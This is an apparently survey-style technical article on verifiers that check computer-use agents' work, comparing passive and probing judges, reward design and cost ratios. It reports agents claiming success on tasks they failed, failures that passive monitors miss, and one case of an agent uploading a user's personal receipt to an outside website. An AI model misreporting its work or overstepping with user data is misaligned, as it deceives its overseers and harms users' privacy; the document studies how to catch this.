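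These numbers illustrate the problem but aren't an estimate of its size. Hidden failures may be rare in this test because many of the web tasks ask the actor to report information, and in shopping tasks the actor is often supposed to stop before paying. A false positive rate near zero is plausible on such tasks, but we can't infer from it how the Universal Verifier would do with unsaved files or settings that never changed.

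The annotators' second look also affected the results. After seeing the verifier's output, they changed 34 individual outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Many of these changes may have been right. One annotator admitted to filling gaps in the evidence with background knowledge, for example by crediting an agent for listing typical services of a parcel pickup point that no screenshot showed. But the published rates for this set, including the 8%, use the revised labels. In a separate comparison with the annotators' first judgments, the Universal Verifier accepted 5% of the failures but rejected 62% of the successes. Its false positive rate is therefore low with either set of labels, but its rate of missed successes depends heavily on the revision.

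### Choosing the best of several attempts

A verifier can improve an agent's results without any training, by choosing which of N attempts at a task to submit. Cui and colleagues derive a formula for how often the submitted attempt is correct. Let p be the actor's success rate on a single attempt and a the verifier's accuracy, which they assume is the same for successes and failures. The probability that the verifier accepts an attempt is

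α = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

The first term covers successes that it recognizes, and the second covers failures that it wrongly accepts. It rejects an attempt with probability β = 1 − α.

The verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts with probability 1 − β^N. The system then picks one of the accepted attempts at random, and this attempt is correct with probability pa/α. If the verifier rejects all N attempts, which happens with probability β^N, the system picks any one of them, and it is correct with probability p(1 − a)/β. Together, the two cases give

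P = (pa/α)(1 − β^N) + p(1 − a)β^(N−1)

Suppose that an actor succeeds 30% of the time and makes five attempts. With a verifier accuracy of 0.8, α is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 and β is 0.62. The first term is 0.63 × 0.91, or about 0.574, and the second is 0.009, so the system submits a correct attempt about 58% of the time. With an accuracy of 0.9, α is 0.34, β is 0.66, and the result is about 70%. A verifier no better than a coin toss would leave the success rate at 30%, while a perfect one would raise it to 83%, the probability that at least one of the five attempts succeeds.

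More attempts can't fully compensate for a poor verifier. As N grows, β^N shrinks toward zero and P approaches pa/α, which is the verifier's precision. In the example, this limit is 63% for the less accurate verifier and 79% for the more accurate one. The limit is below 100% only because the verifier accepts some failed attempts as successes.

Real verifiers aren't equally accurate on successes and failures, so the formula needs a separate rate for each. Let t be the share of successes that the verifier accepts, and f its false positive rate. t replaces a, f replaces 1 − a in the formula for α, and the last term of P becomes p(1 − t)β^(N−1). The next table applies this version to approximate rates from the tests above, again for an actor that succeeds 30% of the time.

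| Verifier | t | f | Correct with 5 attempts | Limit with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | 0.90 | 0.24 | 58% | 62% |
| VAGEN | 0.95 | 0.12 | 70% | 77% |
| Universal Verifier, as measured on the in-house set | 0.68 | 0.01 | 71% | 97% |
| Universal Verifier, if a fifth of failures were hidden | 0.68 | 0.14 | 59% | 68% |

The rates come from different tasks and actors, so the table isn't a ranking of the verifiers. It does show that a strict passive judge can choose very well among attempts if the recordings show the failures. If the recordings hide a fifth of the failures, the judge loses most of its advantage.

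In Cui and colleagues' experiment, choosing among five attempts with VAGEN worked as well as choosing among eight with the other verifiers. The formula may be too optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent. An actor that never presses Apply will fail in the same hidden way each time, and a passive judge may accept all five attempts.

### Using the verdicts as rewards

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker actor from their earlier comparison, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO strengthens the behavior in attempts that earn more reward than the average for the same task. The actor succeeded on 22.4% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks before training, 34.3% after training with VAGEN's verdicts as rewards, and 30.5% after training with ProRe's. Training with the passive judges' verdicts also helped, but less than training with ProRe's. Among the passive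 judges, those that read many screenshots trained better agents than DigiRL, DistRL and WebRL.

The order of the results fits the accuracy comparison, but the gap between VAGEN and ProRe is only 3.8 points, or about 14 of 361 tasks. If each result comes from a single run through the benchmark, its standard error is about 2.5 points, so the gap could be partly luck. Results could also vary between training runs. The rise of almost 12 points over the untrained actor is much harder to attribute to chance.

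Shi and colleagues compared IRA's rewards with those from checking scripts. Training on OSWorld tasks gave a success rate of 34.9% with the scripts and 34.0% with IRA. Training with IRA on automatically generated tasks, which had no scripts, gave 33.5%. These figures compare one source of rewards with another, so they don't show how much the actor gained from training or whether a passive judge would have done as well. But they suggest that an interactive verifier can replace hand-written scripts with little loss in the trained agent's success rate.

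IRA was using Qwen3.6 here, and with that model it had accepted about 10% of the failures on GUI-RewardBench and rejected about 20% of the successes. Training can still work with such errors if they are spread evenly. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 otherwise, a success earns about 0.80 on average and a failure about 0.10. The difference is roughly 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The rewards are noisier, but over thousands of attempts they still reinforce the right behavior.

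Hidden failures are different because the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose the actor saves the file in half of its attempts at a task, and a passive judge can't tell which ones. On that task, t and f are equal, so the actor earns the same average reward whether it saves the file or not. More attempts would average out the noise, but saving would still earn no extra reward. A verifier that opens the file can reward the two kinds of attempt differently, so training can favor saving.

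## Is checking a hidden outcome still cheaper than producing it?

A verifier has to find the saved file before it can open it, and each step takes time and a model call. The *cost ratio* is the number of steps the verifier takes divided by the number the actor takes on the same tasks. At 0.1, checking adds little to the work, while at 1 the verifier takes as many steps as the actor. When the outcome is hidden, the verifier may have to repeat some of the actor's steps, so the ratio may not be as far below 1 as the claim that software tasks are "easy to verify, hard to solve" implies.

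### What the actor and the verifier each pay for

The actor spends steps on navigation to the right place in the software (n_a), on manipulation once it is there (m), and on mistakes, including the work of undoing them (e). The verifier has its own navigation (n_v), which includes any wrong turns, and then only has to read what it finds (r). The cost ratio is

ρ = (n_v + r) / (n_a + m + e)

When the evidence is at the end of the actor's route, n_v and n_a are roughly equal. Checking then takes fewer steps than producing the outcome only if reading the evidence takes fewer steps than the actor's manipulation and mistakes combined. Three invented cases show how much this depends on the task.

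| Invented task | Actor: navigation + manipulation + mistakes | Verifier: navigation + reading | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a book from an online shop | 6 + 12 + 4 = 22 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.14 |
| Turn on one switch at the end of a menu path | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
| Change the copyright line of 40 photos with one batch command | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 6 |

The actor's work on the book purchase leaves a single entry on the order page, which the verifier can reach in two clicks. To check the switch, the verifier follows the same menus as the actor, then looks at the switch instead of clicking it. The photos take a lot of work to check because the copyright line appears only in each photo's information panel, so the verifier has to open all 40 panels.

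The verifier could save steps by checking a sample of the photos. If the batch command had no effect, the first photo will show it. But if the command missed one photo, a random sample of ten has only a one-in-four chance of including it. The verifier can stop as soon as it finds a photo the command missed, but it has to check all 40 to confirm a success. The number of steps needed for checking can therefore depend on the verdict as well as the task.

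The actor's mistakes count in the denominator, so they lower the ratio without making checking easier. If the actor wastes ten steps before finding the switch, for example, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.33. As actors improve, e shrinks, and m also shrinks if they learn to use batch commands. The ratio will then rise unless verifiers also waste fewer steps. The published step counts come from 2025 models, so they may not describe current ones.

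The verifier also starts where the actor stopped, an advantage that the invented cases leave out. Dai and colleagues note that this makes navigation easier for ProRe's evaluator agent. In one example, the actor took 11 steps to move a note between folders and finished inside the notes app. The evaluator agent then needed only five steps to find the note in its new folder.

The recording can shorten the verifier's work too. In another of their tasks, the actor must merge three notes into a new one, and the probing task covers only the new note's contents. To judge whether the text is right, the verifier also needs the contents of the three original notes. If the actor opened all three, the recording already has this information. If it skipped one, the verifier has to open that note, which makes the check longer.

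For tasks that only look something up, a probe can amount to doing the task again. In one example, a user asks how much spirulina a recipe in the Joplin notes app requires, and ProRe's probing task is to find that same quantity. The original task involves no manipulation that the probe could skip, so checking should take about as much work as doing the task. A verifier that probes selectively, though, could usually rely on the recording instead.

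### The measured ratios

Dai and colleagues compared the difficulty of probing and acting by having the same agent, V-Droid, do both on three sets of phone tasks. Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with an actor that used the same model, and also ran ProRe on their desktop tasks. The ratios in the table are calculated from the average step counts the two groups report.

| Verifier | Tasks | Actor's steps | Verifier's steps | Cost ratio |
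|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe | AndroidWorld (phone) | 14.7 | 6.2 | 0.42 |
| ProRe | AndroidLab (phone) | 11.8 | 6.1 | 0.52 |
| ProRe | MobileAgentBench (phone) | 11.9 | 6.8 | 0.57 |
| VAGEN | AndroidWorld (phone) | 23.6 | 16.5 | 0.70 |
| VAGEN | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 28.5 | 17.4 | 0.61 |
| ProRe, run by Cui and colleagues | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 28.5 | 25.2 | 0.88 |

Every ratio of verifier steps to actor steps is below 1, but none is close to the 0.14 for the book purchase. On average, the verifier takes between an eighth and three fifths fewer steps than the actor.

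Probing was also more reliable than acting. V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks and 53.6% of the users' tasks on AndroidWorld, 64.0% and 44.0% on MobileAgentBench, and 65.9% and 27.5% on AndroidLab. Its success rate at probing hardly changed between benchmarks, even where it failed most of the users' tasks. This supports Dai and colleagues' argument that reaching a page is easier than making an unbroken run of correct changes. Dividing the average steps by the success rate gives about 9 steps per completed probe on AndroidWorld and about 27 per completed user task, a ratio of 0.34.

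Still, about a third of the probes failed. A verifier that takes six steps without finding the evidence has saved no work, and it may not detect that its probe failed. ProRe usually limits a probe to the length of the actor's own attempt. If that limit applied in this comparison, no task could have a ratio above 1. A check like the one on the 40 photos would run out of steps and count as a failed probe, which would lower the success rate, but the average number of steps would still look modest.

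ProRe's ratio is much higher on the desktop than on phones. Desktop applications have more windows and menus, which could add steps to the check, but the two tests also used different models, so the device may not be the only reason. Dai and colleagues also count steps differently from Cui and colleagues. Dai and colleagues' figure of 6.2 covers the evaluator agent's steps on the phone and leaves out the model calls that plan the probe and compare the claims. VAGEN's 17.4 steps include looking up old screenshots, which requires no contact with the software. These lookups seem to save steps overall. When Cui and colleagues removed the screenshot retrieval tool, VAGEN's average rose to 21.3 steps, presumably because it had to probe the software for evidence already in the recording.

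### Problems with the averages

Cui and colleagues also support "easy to verify, hard to solve" by comparing a verifier's accuracy with an actor's success rate, but higher accuracy doesn't show that verification is easier. On OSWorld-Verified, the verifier was right 83.1% of the time, while the actor succeeded on 55.9% of the tasks. Because the verifier answers a yes-or-no question, it could always match the actor's success rate by accepting every attempt without looking. When the actor fails more than half the time, rejecting every attempt would do even better. With the weaker actor, which succeeded 22.4% of the time, a verifier that did this would be right 77.6% of the time. Dai and colleagues' comparison is sounder because both of its percentages are shares of completed tasks.

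Much of the verifier's apparent saving in steps may come from attempts in which the actor got lost. Cui and colleagues allowed the actor up to 50 steps and the verifier up to 30, so a lost actor could run up a large total. If the failed attempts averaged 40 steps, the successful ones would have averaged about 19. A verifier that took 17.4 steps on every attempt would then have used 0.9 times as many steps as the actor on the successful ones.

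Dividing one average by another also gives long tasks more weight. A short task where the verifier takes twice as many steps as the actor barely affects the result if the other tasks take the actor 30 steps or more. In the Do Not Disturb attempt, for example, the actor took five steps, including its report of success, and VAGEN took ten to find out that the switch was still off. Even if VAGEN had stopped as soon as it saw the switch, it would have taken more steps than the actor. Much of VAGEN's work came from not knowing where to look, since a verifier that knew where to click would have needed only one click and one look.

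The most serious problem is that every average mixes visible and hidden outcomes. VAGEN can stop after reading the recording, and these quick verdicts lower its average but don't measure how many steps it takes to check a hidden outcome. Cui and colleagues' other tests allow a rough estimate. Without any tools for acting in the software, VAGEN averaged 6.4 steps. If it also takes about 6.4 steps on the attempts it doesn't probe, the overall average of 17.4 implies the following average number of steps for the attempts it does probe.

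| Share of attempts that VAGEN probes | Implied steps on those attempts | Divided by the actor's average of 28.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.4 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 21.1 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 24.7 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 28.4 | 1.00 |

The share can't be much lower than half, because the implied number of steps would then exceed the limit of 30. The estimate may be too low for the probed attempts, since VAGEN can settle an easy case in a single step. But the actor may also have taken more than 28.5 steps on those attempts, which would reduce the ratio. The figures are therefore compatible with either a moderate saving in steps on hidden outcomes or no saving.

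### What the extra steps buy

Removing VAGEN's access to the software cut its average from 17.4 steps to 6.4 and lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points. Over 100 attempts, access therefore takes about 1,100 more steps and produces four to five more correct verdicts. That is about 240 steps per additional correct verdict, roughly what the actor uses in eight attempts. With the weaker actor, the difference was 8.4 steps and 5.8 points, or about 145 steps per additional correct verdict. These figures use the labels from the benchmark's scripts. Each additional correct verdict may take fewer steps with the corrected labels, which widened VAGEN's lead over the passive judges.

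Nearly all of the extra steps came from operating the interface. When Cui and colleagues removed only VAGEN's ability to click and type, leaving it with commands, it averaged 7.2 steps and was 79.4% accurate. Clicking and typing had added about ten steps per attempt and 3.7 points of accuracy. Checking with commands takes far fewer steps where they are available, but commands couldn't replace the interface in this test.

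Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on what else they could be used for. In Cui and colleagues' experiment on choosing among several attempts, VAGEN did as well with five attempts as the other verifiers did with eight. If these attempts had the average lengths given above, five attempts with VAGEN took 5 × (28.5 + 17.4), or about 230 steps. Eight attempts with a passive judge took 8 × 28.5, or 228 steps, plus one model call for each verdict. By this count, looking for hidden evidence saved no steps compared with making three more attempts. ProRe, another interactive verifier, would have taken about 430 steps for its eight attempts, so VAGEN has a clear advantage over it.

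However, more attempts won't tell the user whether one particular payment went through. They can also be expensive or harmful, as with a purchase, and probing may then be the better choice even if it takes more steps than the attempt it checks. The number of steps rises quickly if the verifier also checks its own work. Cui and colleagues improved VAGEN's accuracy by running it several times on the same attempt and taking a majority vote. Three runs at 17.4 steps each would take about 1.8 times as many steps as the attempt itself.

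Counting steps gives equal weight to a click, a shell command and a long piece of reasoning, so it helps to compare costs in money too. Dai and colleagues put ProRe's cost at $0.063 per verdict, and they estimate that a 30-step attempt by a 72-billion-parameter agent costs about $0.92 on rented hardware. The ratio is only 0.07, far below the ratio in steps. But the $0.063 covers only planning the probe (about $0.013) and producing the claims and the verdict ($0.050), not the evaluator agent's own steps. Six steps at the actor's price would add about $0.18 and raise the ratio to roughly 0.27. ProRe's standard evaluator agent is a smaller and cheaper model, so the real ratio is probably between 0.07 and 0.27.

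The omission matters because the ProRe paper also argues that the method pays for itself. The paper calculates the cost of collecting 1,000 correctly identified successes from an actor that succeeds 60% of the time. ProRe would need about 1,779 attempts, and StepCritic, the most accurate passive judge in the paper's tests, would need about 1,885 because it overlooks more successes. Including the cost of the verdicts, the total is $1,749 for ProRe and $1,767 for StepCritic. The $18 difference disappears if the evaluator agent's steps cost more than one cent per attempt. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by failures that a verifier accepts, and including it would favor the more accurate verifier.

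### A high price paid rarely

Even a probe that takes more steps than the original task adds little to the total if the verifier seldom needs one. If probing takes twice as many steps as acting, but only 5% of attempts require it, probing adds 10% to the actor's steps. If seven in eight attempts require it, as in the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built around hidden evidence, it adds 175%.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that probes can be rare in practice. In their system, VeriCUA, a trained model called the Judge reads the recording of an attempt and either gives a verdict or starts a probe, in which a separate agent inspects the software. They logged all of the Judge's decisions while using VeriCUA to supply rewards for training an actor. The Judge tried to start a probe in only 4.28% of them. Judging an attempt with a probe takes more than one decision, so the share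 of attempts with a probe may be slightly different, but it would still be a few percent.

Each attempt allows at most two rounds of probing, with up to 15 steps in each. Even if every probed attempt had used all 30 steps, which is also the actor's limit for one attempt, the average across all attempts would have been only about 1.3 probing steps. Checking a hidden outcome can therefore take as many steps as producing it, even when the average ratio of checking steps to acting steps is near zero.

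The low rate reflects the conditions of the experiment. In training, the Judge received a reward of 1.0 for a correct verdict without a probe and 0.7 for a correct verdict with one, which discouraged probing. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained version of the same system tried to probe in only 5.70% of its decisions. The tasks and the actor also mattered. All 206 tasks used a single application, and the actor was a small model whose failures may often have been obvious from the screenshots.

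The Judge probably lost some accuracy by probing so rarely. During this training, its verdicts disagreed with the checking scripts 18.6% of the time. Successes that the Judge rejected can explain at most 4.6 points of this, and verdicts it left open another 0.4. The rest, more than 13% of all verdicts, must be attempts that the Judge accepted and the scripts failed. Since it rarely probed, the Judge must have accepted most of these from the recording alone. Some may be genuine successes that the scripts wrongly failed, as Cui and colleagues found with 34 attempts on similar tasks. But others are likely to be hidden failures that the Judge wrongly accepted without probing.

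The same Judge must have probed more often in a separate test on 414 recorded desktop attempts. It agreed with the scripts 74.1% of the time without probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing. Probing can change the verdict only on attempts the Judge probes, so it must have probed at least 7.9% of them. Part of the improvement came from attempts where the Judge would otherwise have left its verdict open, which counts as an error. The 4.28% therefore measures one verifier's behavior on one set of tasks, and hidden outcomes may be considerably more common than that.

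### When the interface doesn't display the state

All of these measurements come from software designed for people to use. The theory of finite-state machines describes what can happen when software isn't designed this way. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states, and each input produces an output and either changes the state or leaves it the same. A tester who knows the machine's design but not its current state can find out the state only by sending inputs and watching the outputs. A verifier that can only click and take screenshots is in much the same position.

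Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, studied how hard it is to identify a machine's hidden state with a *distinguishing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine started in. For some machines, even the shortest such sequence is exponentially long in the number of states, which makes it impractical for all but small machines. If the tester has to fix the whole sequence in advance, just deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

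Testing is much easier if the tester can choose each input after seeing the previous output. Lee and Yannakakis found an efficient way to decide whether such an adaptive test exists. According to slides by Yannakakis (2006), the test's length grows at most with the square of the number of states. Yannakakis also notes in the slides that some machines have no such test, even when no two of their states behave identically. An input can send two states to the same next state with the same output, and the tester then can't tell which of the two the machine was in.

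A verifier has the narrower task of determining whether the software is in a state that counts as success, but this can still be difficult. Some states have no series of inputs that distinguishes them from all other states, and deciding whether a given state has one is also PSPACE-complete. A machine can enter a state after one input and require an enormous number to confirm it, so checking an outcome is not generally guaranteed to take fewer inputs than producing it.

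*Conformance Testing*, by Lee and Yannakakis, applies the same model to software, to ensure that a program conforms to its design. A person can check 30 independent switches in an ordinary application by opening the settings page and reading it. Those switches have about a billion possible states, so checking them by this standard would take about a billion squared steps, more than any verifier could take.

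The settings page is what testing theorists call a *status message*, a response that shows the machine's state. Designers include order pages, sent folders and settings menus because users also need to know what they have bought, sent or changed. The verifier rarely needs to read the whole page, since if the user asked for one switch, the other 29 don't matter. And because the verifier sees each screen before choosing its next action, it can follow the menus and turn back when it opens the wrong one. The effort of checking therefore depends mainly on how many menus lie between the current screen and the right page, which is why the ratio for the invented switch is 1 rather than in the millions.

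Applications are less helpful when the user cares about future behavior. Suppose the actor sets up a rule that forwards every invoice to an accountant. Reading the saved rule on the settings page is quick, but it only shows that the rule exists, not whether it will catch the invoices that arrive next month. To test that, the verifier would have to send different kinds of messages and wait to see which ones the application forwards, which could take far more steps than writing the rule did.

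## How does the verifier know where to look and when to stop?

The Presenter Console in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, gives the speaker a private view of the slides and notes. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the actor had to turn this feature off, but the setting never appears in the recording, so the verifier had to find it. The agent that inspected the software was first told only to check that the Presenter Console was disabled, and it took nine steps without finding the setting. When the check also included the setting's location, under Tools → Options, the same agent found it in two steps.

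In another of their cases, which concerns when to stop, the actor had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the verifier, directed the inspecting agent to compare the presentation slide by slide, and the agent kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. Wang and colleagues' trained verifier directed the agent to look for a slide without notes and stopped when the agent found one. Checking every slide is necessary only to prove that the attempt succeeded, because one slide without notes proves that it failed.

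If k of the N slides have no notes and the verifier opens slides in random order, it opens (N + 1)/(k + 1) slides on average to find the first one without notes. With 20 slides, that is about five if three are missing notes and about ten if only one is. If every slide has notes, the verifier has to open all 20. Looking for a counterexample therefore saves steps only when the agent's attempt has failed. If the verifier reaches its step limit without finding a counterexample, it still has to decide how much evidence an incomplete search provides.

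### Writing the checks

In Wang and colleagues' VeriCUA, the Judge decides what to check and when to stop, and the agent that operates the software is called the *Probe*. The Judge reads the user's instruction, the list of the actor's actions and the most recent screenshots. It then writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. It returns success if every check is satisfied and failure if any check is violated, so one empty slide is enough for a failure verdict. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved checks to the Probe.

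The Probe is prompted to inspect the software without finishing or repairing the actor's work. When it finds evidence for a check, it records the new status and attaches a screenshot. The Judge sees only these updates and screenshots, not the steps the Probe took. It then gives a verdict or sends the Probe back for a second and final round.

The Judge writes the checks once and can't reword them after the first round. The second round continues from the screen where the first ended, but the Probe doesn't remember where it has already looked. If a check names the wrong menu, the Probe gets the same wrong directions twice. So a lot depends on how well the Judge writes the checks, which it does before anyone has looked at the software.

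Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA avoids some of this risk by inspecting the application before it writes its requirements. In their comparison, checking programs that a model wrote without first inspecting the application sometimes searched the wrong places. On ScienceBoard, these programs accepted 21.7% of the failed attempts, while VeriCUA accepted 5.4%. Part of that difference comes from VeriCUA's ability to withhold a verdict.

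### Training the Judge

Wang and colleagues train the Judge but keep the Probe's parameters fixed, so any improvement must come from the Judge's checks and decisions. Users can also replace the Probe without retraining the Judge.

In the first stage of training, the Judge learns to imitate a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, which verified a set of recorded attempts using the same procedure. Wang and colleagues kept about 1,270 examples from the runs in which Kimi-K2.6's verdict matched the checking script's, and used them to train three small versions of the Judge, with roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters.

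In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the Judge verifies new attempts at 280 OSWorld tasks. Its reward for each verdict depends on whether the verdict matches the script and whether the Judge used the Probe.

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how sure the Judge should be before it stops. Let c be the probability that its verdict is correct if it relies on the recording, and q the probability that it is correct after using the Probe. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, the expected rewards are

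- without the Probe: c − 0.7(1 − c) = 1.7c − 0.7
- with the Probe: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Using the Probe raises the Judge's expected reward only if c is less than (q + 0.4)/1.7. Here c is the chance that the Judge's verdict is correct without probing, and q is the chance that it is correct after probing. Even if probing always led to the correct verdict, the threshold would be about 0.82, so a Judge that is 85% sure the actor saved a file gets a higher average reward by accepting the attempt than by opening the file. If verdicts after probing are correct 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.71. This may help explain why the Judge probed so rarely when its verdicts were used to train an actor. The reward also penalizes false positives and missed successes equally.

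An unresolved verdict scores lower than a wrong one, so the Judge always scores higher by guessing. If the Probe has looked at 15 of 20 slides and found notes on all 15, the Judge does better by accepting the attempt than by leaving the verdict unresolved. Sun and colleagues let their verifier withhold a verdict in such cases, which is safer when a user will use the verdict to decide whether to rely on the work.

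The reward then has to be turned into a training signal. GRPO won't work here, because it compares attempts that begin from the same starting point, and each terminal state allows only one verification attempt. Wang and colleagues instead use a method called REINFORCE++, which compares attempts made from different terminal states. For an attempt with reward r, the training signal is

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

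where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a batch contained just the rewards 1.0, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.7, the mean would be 0.175 and the signals would be about 1.18, 0.75, −0.68 and −1.25. Training makes the Judge's output more likely when the signal is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Everything the Judge writes during an attempt gets the same signal, so a good check and a good decision to stop get equal credit. The signal also isn't adjusted for how hard the terminal state was to judge, so a correct verdict on an obvious failure earns as much as an equally quick correct verdict on a difficult case. This makes the signal noisier than a comparison between attempts from the same state, but training on many attempts can average out the noise.

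### What the Judge learned

Wang and colleagues tested the Judges on 414 attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks, 100 at MobileWorld's phone tasks, and 100 at WebArena-Verified's web tasks. They trained the Judges only on OSWorld. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the benchmarks' scripts. "Prompted" Judges follow the same procedure but were not trained for it.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
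|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 4 billion parameters | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| Prompted, Kimi-K2.6 | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| Prompted, GPT-5.4 | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| Trained, 1 billion parameters | 77.11 | 75.50 | 62.25 | 71.62 |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

The prompted Judges in the table all average between 68% and 70%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than model size. The separate desktop and phone results support a weaker conclusion, that training brought a small model up to GPT-5.4's level on desktop tasks and well past it on phone tasks. On the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored eight points more than the prompted 4-billion-parameter model and about the same as the trained one. Its average is low because it did badly on the phone tasks.

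Wang and colleagues also gave the two large models two examples of well-written checks, which changed the models' averages by about a point at most. The examples showed only how to word a check, not where a verifier had found its evidence or why it had stopped. A prompt that included those things might have helped more.

Most of the improvement on the desktop came from the first stage, imitation, which raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.00%. The Judge already outperformed its teacher, Kimi-K2.6, after the first stage, presumably because Wang and colleagues had removed the examples the teacher got wrong. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the verdicts for which the Judge used the Probe, as one would expect if it was learning to write better checks.

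Probing raised the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld by nearly eight points, with most of the gain coming from the first round. A second round may add little if it repeats the unresolved checks in the same words.

Wang and colleagues examined how well the Judges directed the Probe in 33 OSWorld cases where the recording lacked the decisive evidence but the Probe could reach it through the interface.

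| Share of the Probe's actions | Directed by GPT-5.4 | Directed by the trained Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at relevant evidence | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Aimless scrolling or waiting | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Return to something already inspected | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Exploration that led nowhere | 25.4% | 21.7% |

The trained Judge gave clearly better directions, although more than a fifth of the Probe's actions were still unproductive. These percentages describe the search rather than the verdicts. The two Judges were about equally accurate on OSWorld as a whole, so the main benefit of better directions there seems to be a shorter search. The trained Judge used 56.9% fewer Probe tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes) than GPT-5.4 with examples.

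Good directions may also reduce the need for a capable Probe. Wang and colleagues tried three Probes from the same model family, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and agreement stayed between 82.00% and 82.73%. The choice of evaluator agent made a larger difference in ProRe, where Dai and colleagues report accuracies from 85.7% to 93.1% with five different agents. Skill may matter more there because the agents get a short request and have to work out the route themselves. But the agents also came from different model families, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

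The trained Judge may have learned where particular programs keep their settings rather than a general way to search. The test attempts on OSWorld were new, but the tasks and applications may have been familiar from training. A Judge that has seen many LibreOffice tasks can know that a setting is under Tools → Options without being any better at finding settings in unfamiliar software. The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge improved on its prompted version by 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and only 1.25 on WebArena-Verified, which fits this explanation fairly well.

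The best score on WebArena-Verified in the test was 62.75%, so more than a third of the verdicts were wrong. With only 100 attempts, a gain of 1.25 points could easily be chance. If errors were equally likely on successes and failures, a Judge this accurate would not help much in choosing among attempts. An actor that succeeds 30% of the time would reach only about 42%, even with a very large number of attempts to choose from. The score may be low partly because some of the web tasks involve finding information, such as how many reviews a shop received in April 2023, and the Probe has to find the number again to check the answer.

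Wang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train an actor, and counted how many of 280 OSWorld tasks it could solve at least once in four attempts. The share rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more tasks. The actor gained five tasks when the rewards came from the prompted version of the same verifier, and four when they came from ZeroGUI, a passive judge. Training the Judge therefore added about four tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

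### The trajectory as a map

A verifier doesn't have to know an application in advance if the recording shows where the actor went. In the slide-notes task, for example, the list of actions may show which slides the actor edited. A verifier looking for a counterexample could then check the other slides first.

Cui and colleagues found that when VAGEN didn't have the tool for retrieving old screenshots, it took about four more steps on the stronger actor's attempts and about five more on the weaker actor's (20.7 instead of 15.3). It also looked at about 18 images per attempt instead of 12, because it had to take new screenshots to replace the ones it couldn't retrieve.

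In the Do Not Disturb run, VAGEN could tell that the power menu was the wrong panel because it had seen the right one in one of the actor's screenshots. A verifier that had never seen the right panel might have kept searching the power menu or concluded that the switch didn't exist.

ProRe's reasoner does not have the agent's trajectory when it plans its probing tasks. Cui and colleagues think the tasks it invents without the trajectory do less harm on phones, where the apps are simpler. ProRe was 1.7 points behind VAGEN on AndroidWorld and 5.6 points behind on the desktop, which is consistent with their view. However, ProRe differs from VAGEN in several other ways, so the missing trajectory may explain only part of the gap.

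Dai and colleagues tested how poor directions affect a probe by comparing ProRe's planned probing tasks with a fixed question about the key states to verify. The version without probing wrongly accepted 7.7% of all attempts and wrongly rejected 3.4%.

| Version | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with the fixed question | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
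| Probing with planned tasks | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |

The fixed question removed most of the false positives but more than doubled the missed successes, so accuracy hardly changed. Missed successes probably rose because the evaluator agent often looked in the wrong place and found nothing, which made a good attempt look like a failure. Planning recovered some of those successes, but the reasoner had to plan from the instruction alone. The version with planned tasks still rejected twice as many successes as the version that never probed.

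The trajectory is even more important when the verifier also has to look for damage. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that judges whether an agent completed its task and whether it did anything unsafe along the way. In one case, the task was to convert a document to PDF, and the actor did it by uploading a personal receipt to an outside website. Only the list of actions would lead a verifier to check for an upload, because nothing in the user's instruction suggests one.

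SCOUT first gives a model the instruction, the initial screenshot and the actor's actions, but no tools, and asks it to list what the verifier should investigate. A second agent then inspects the software for at most 20 turns. Chen and colleagues separate the two stages because the model reasons less about what to look for when it can start looking immediately. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 1,642 reasoning tokens when it wrote the list in a separate stage without tools, and 204 when a single prompt asked it to write the list and then investigate.

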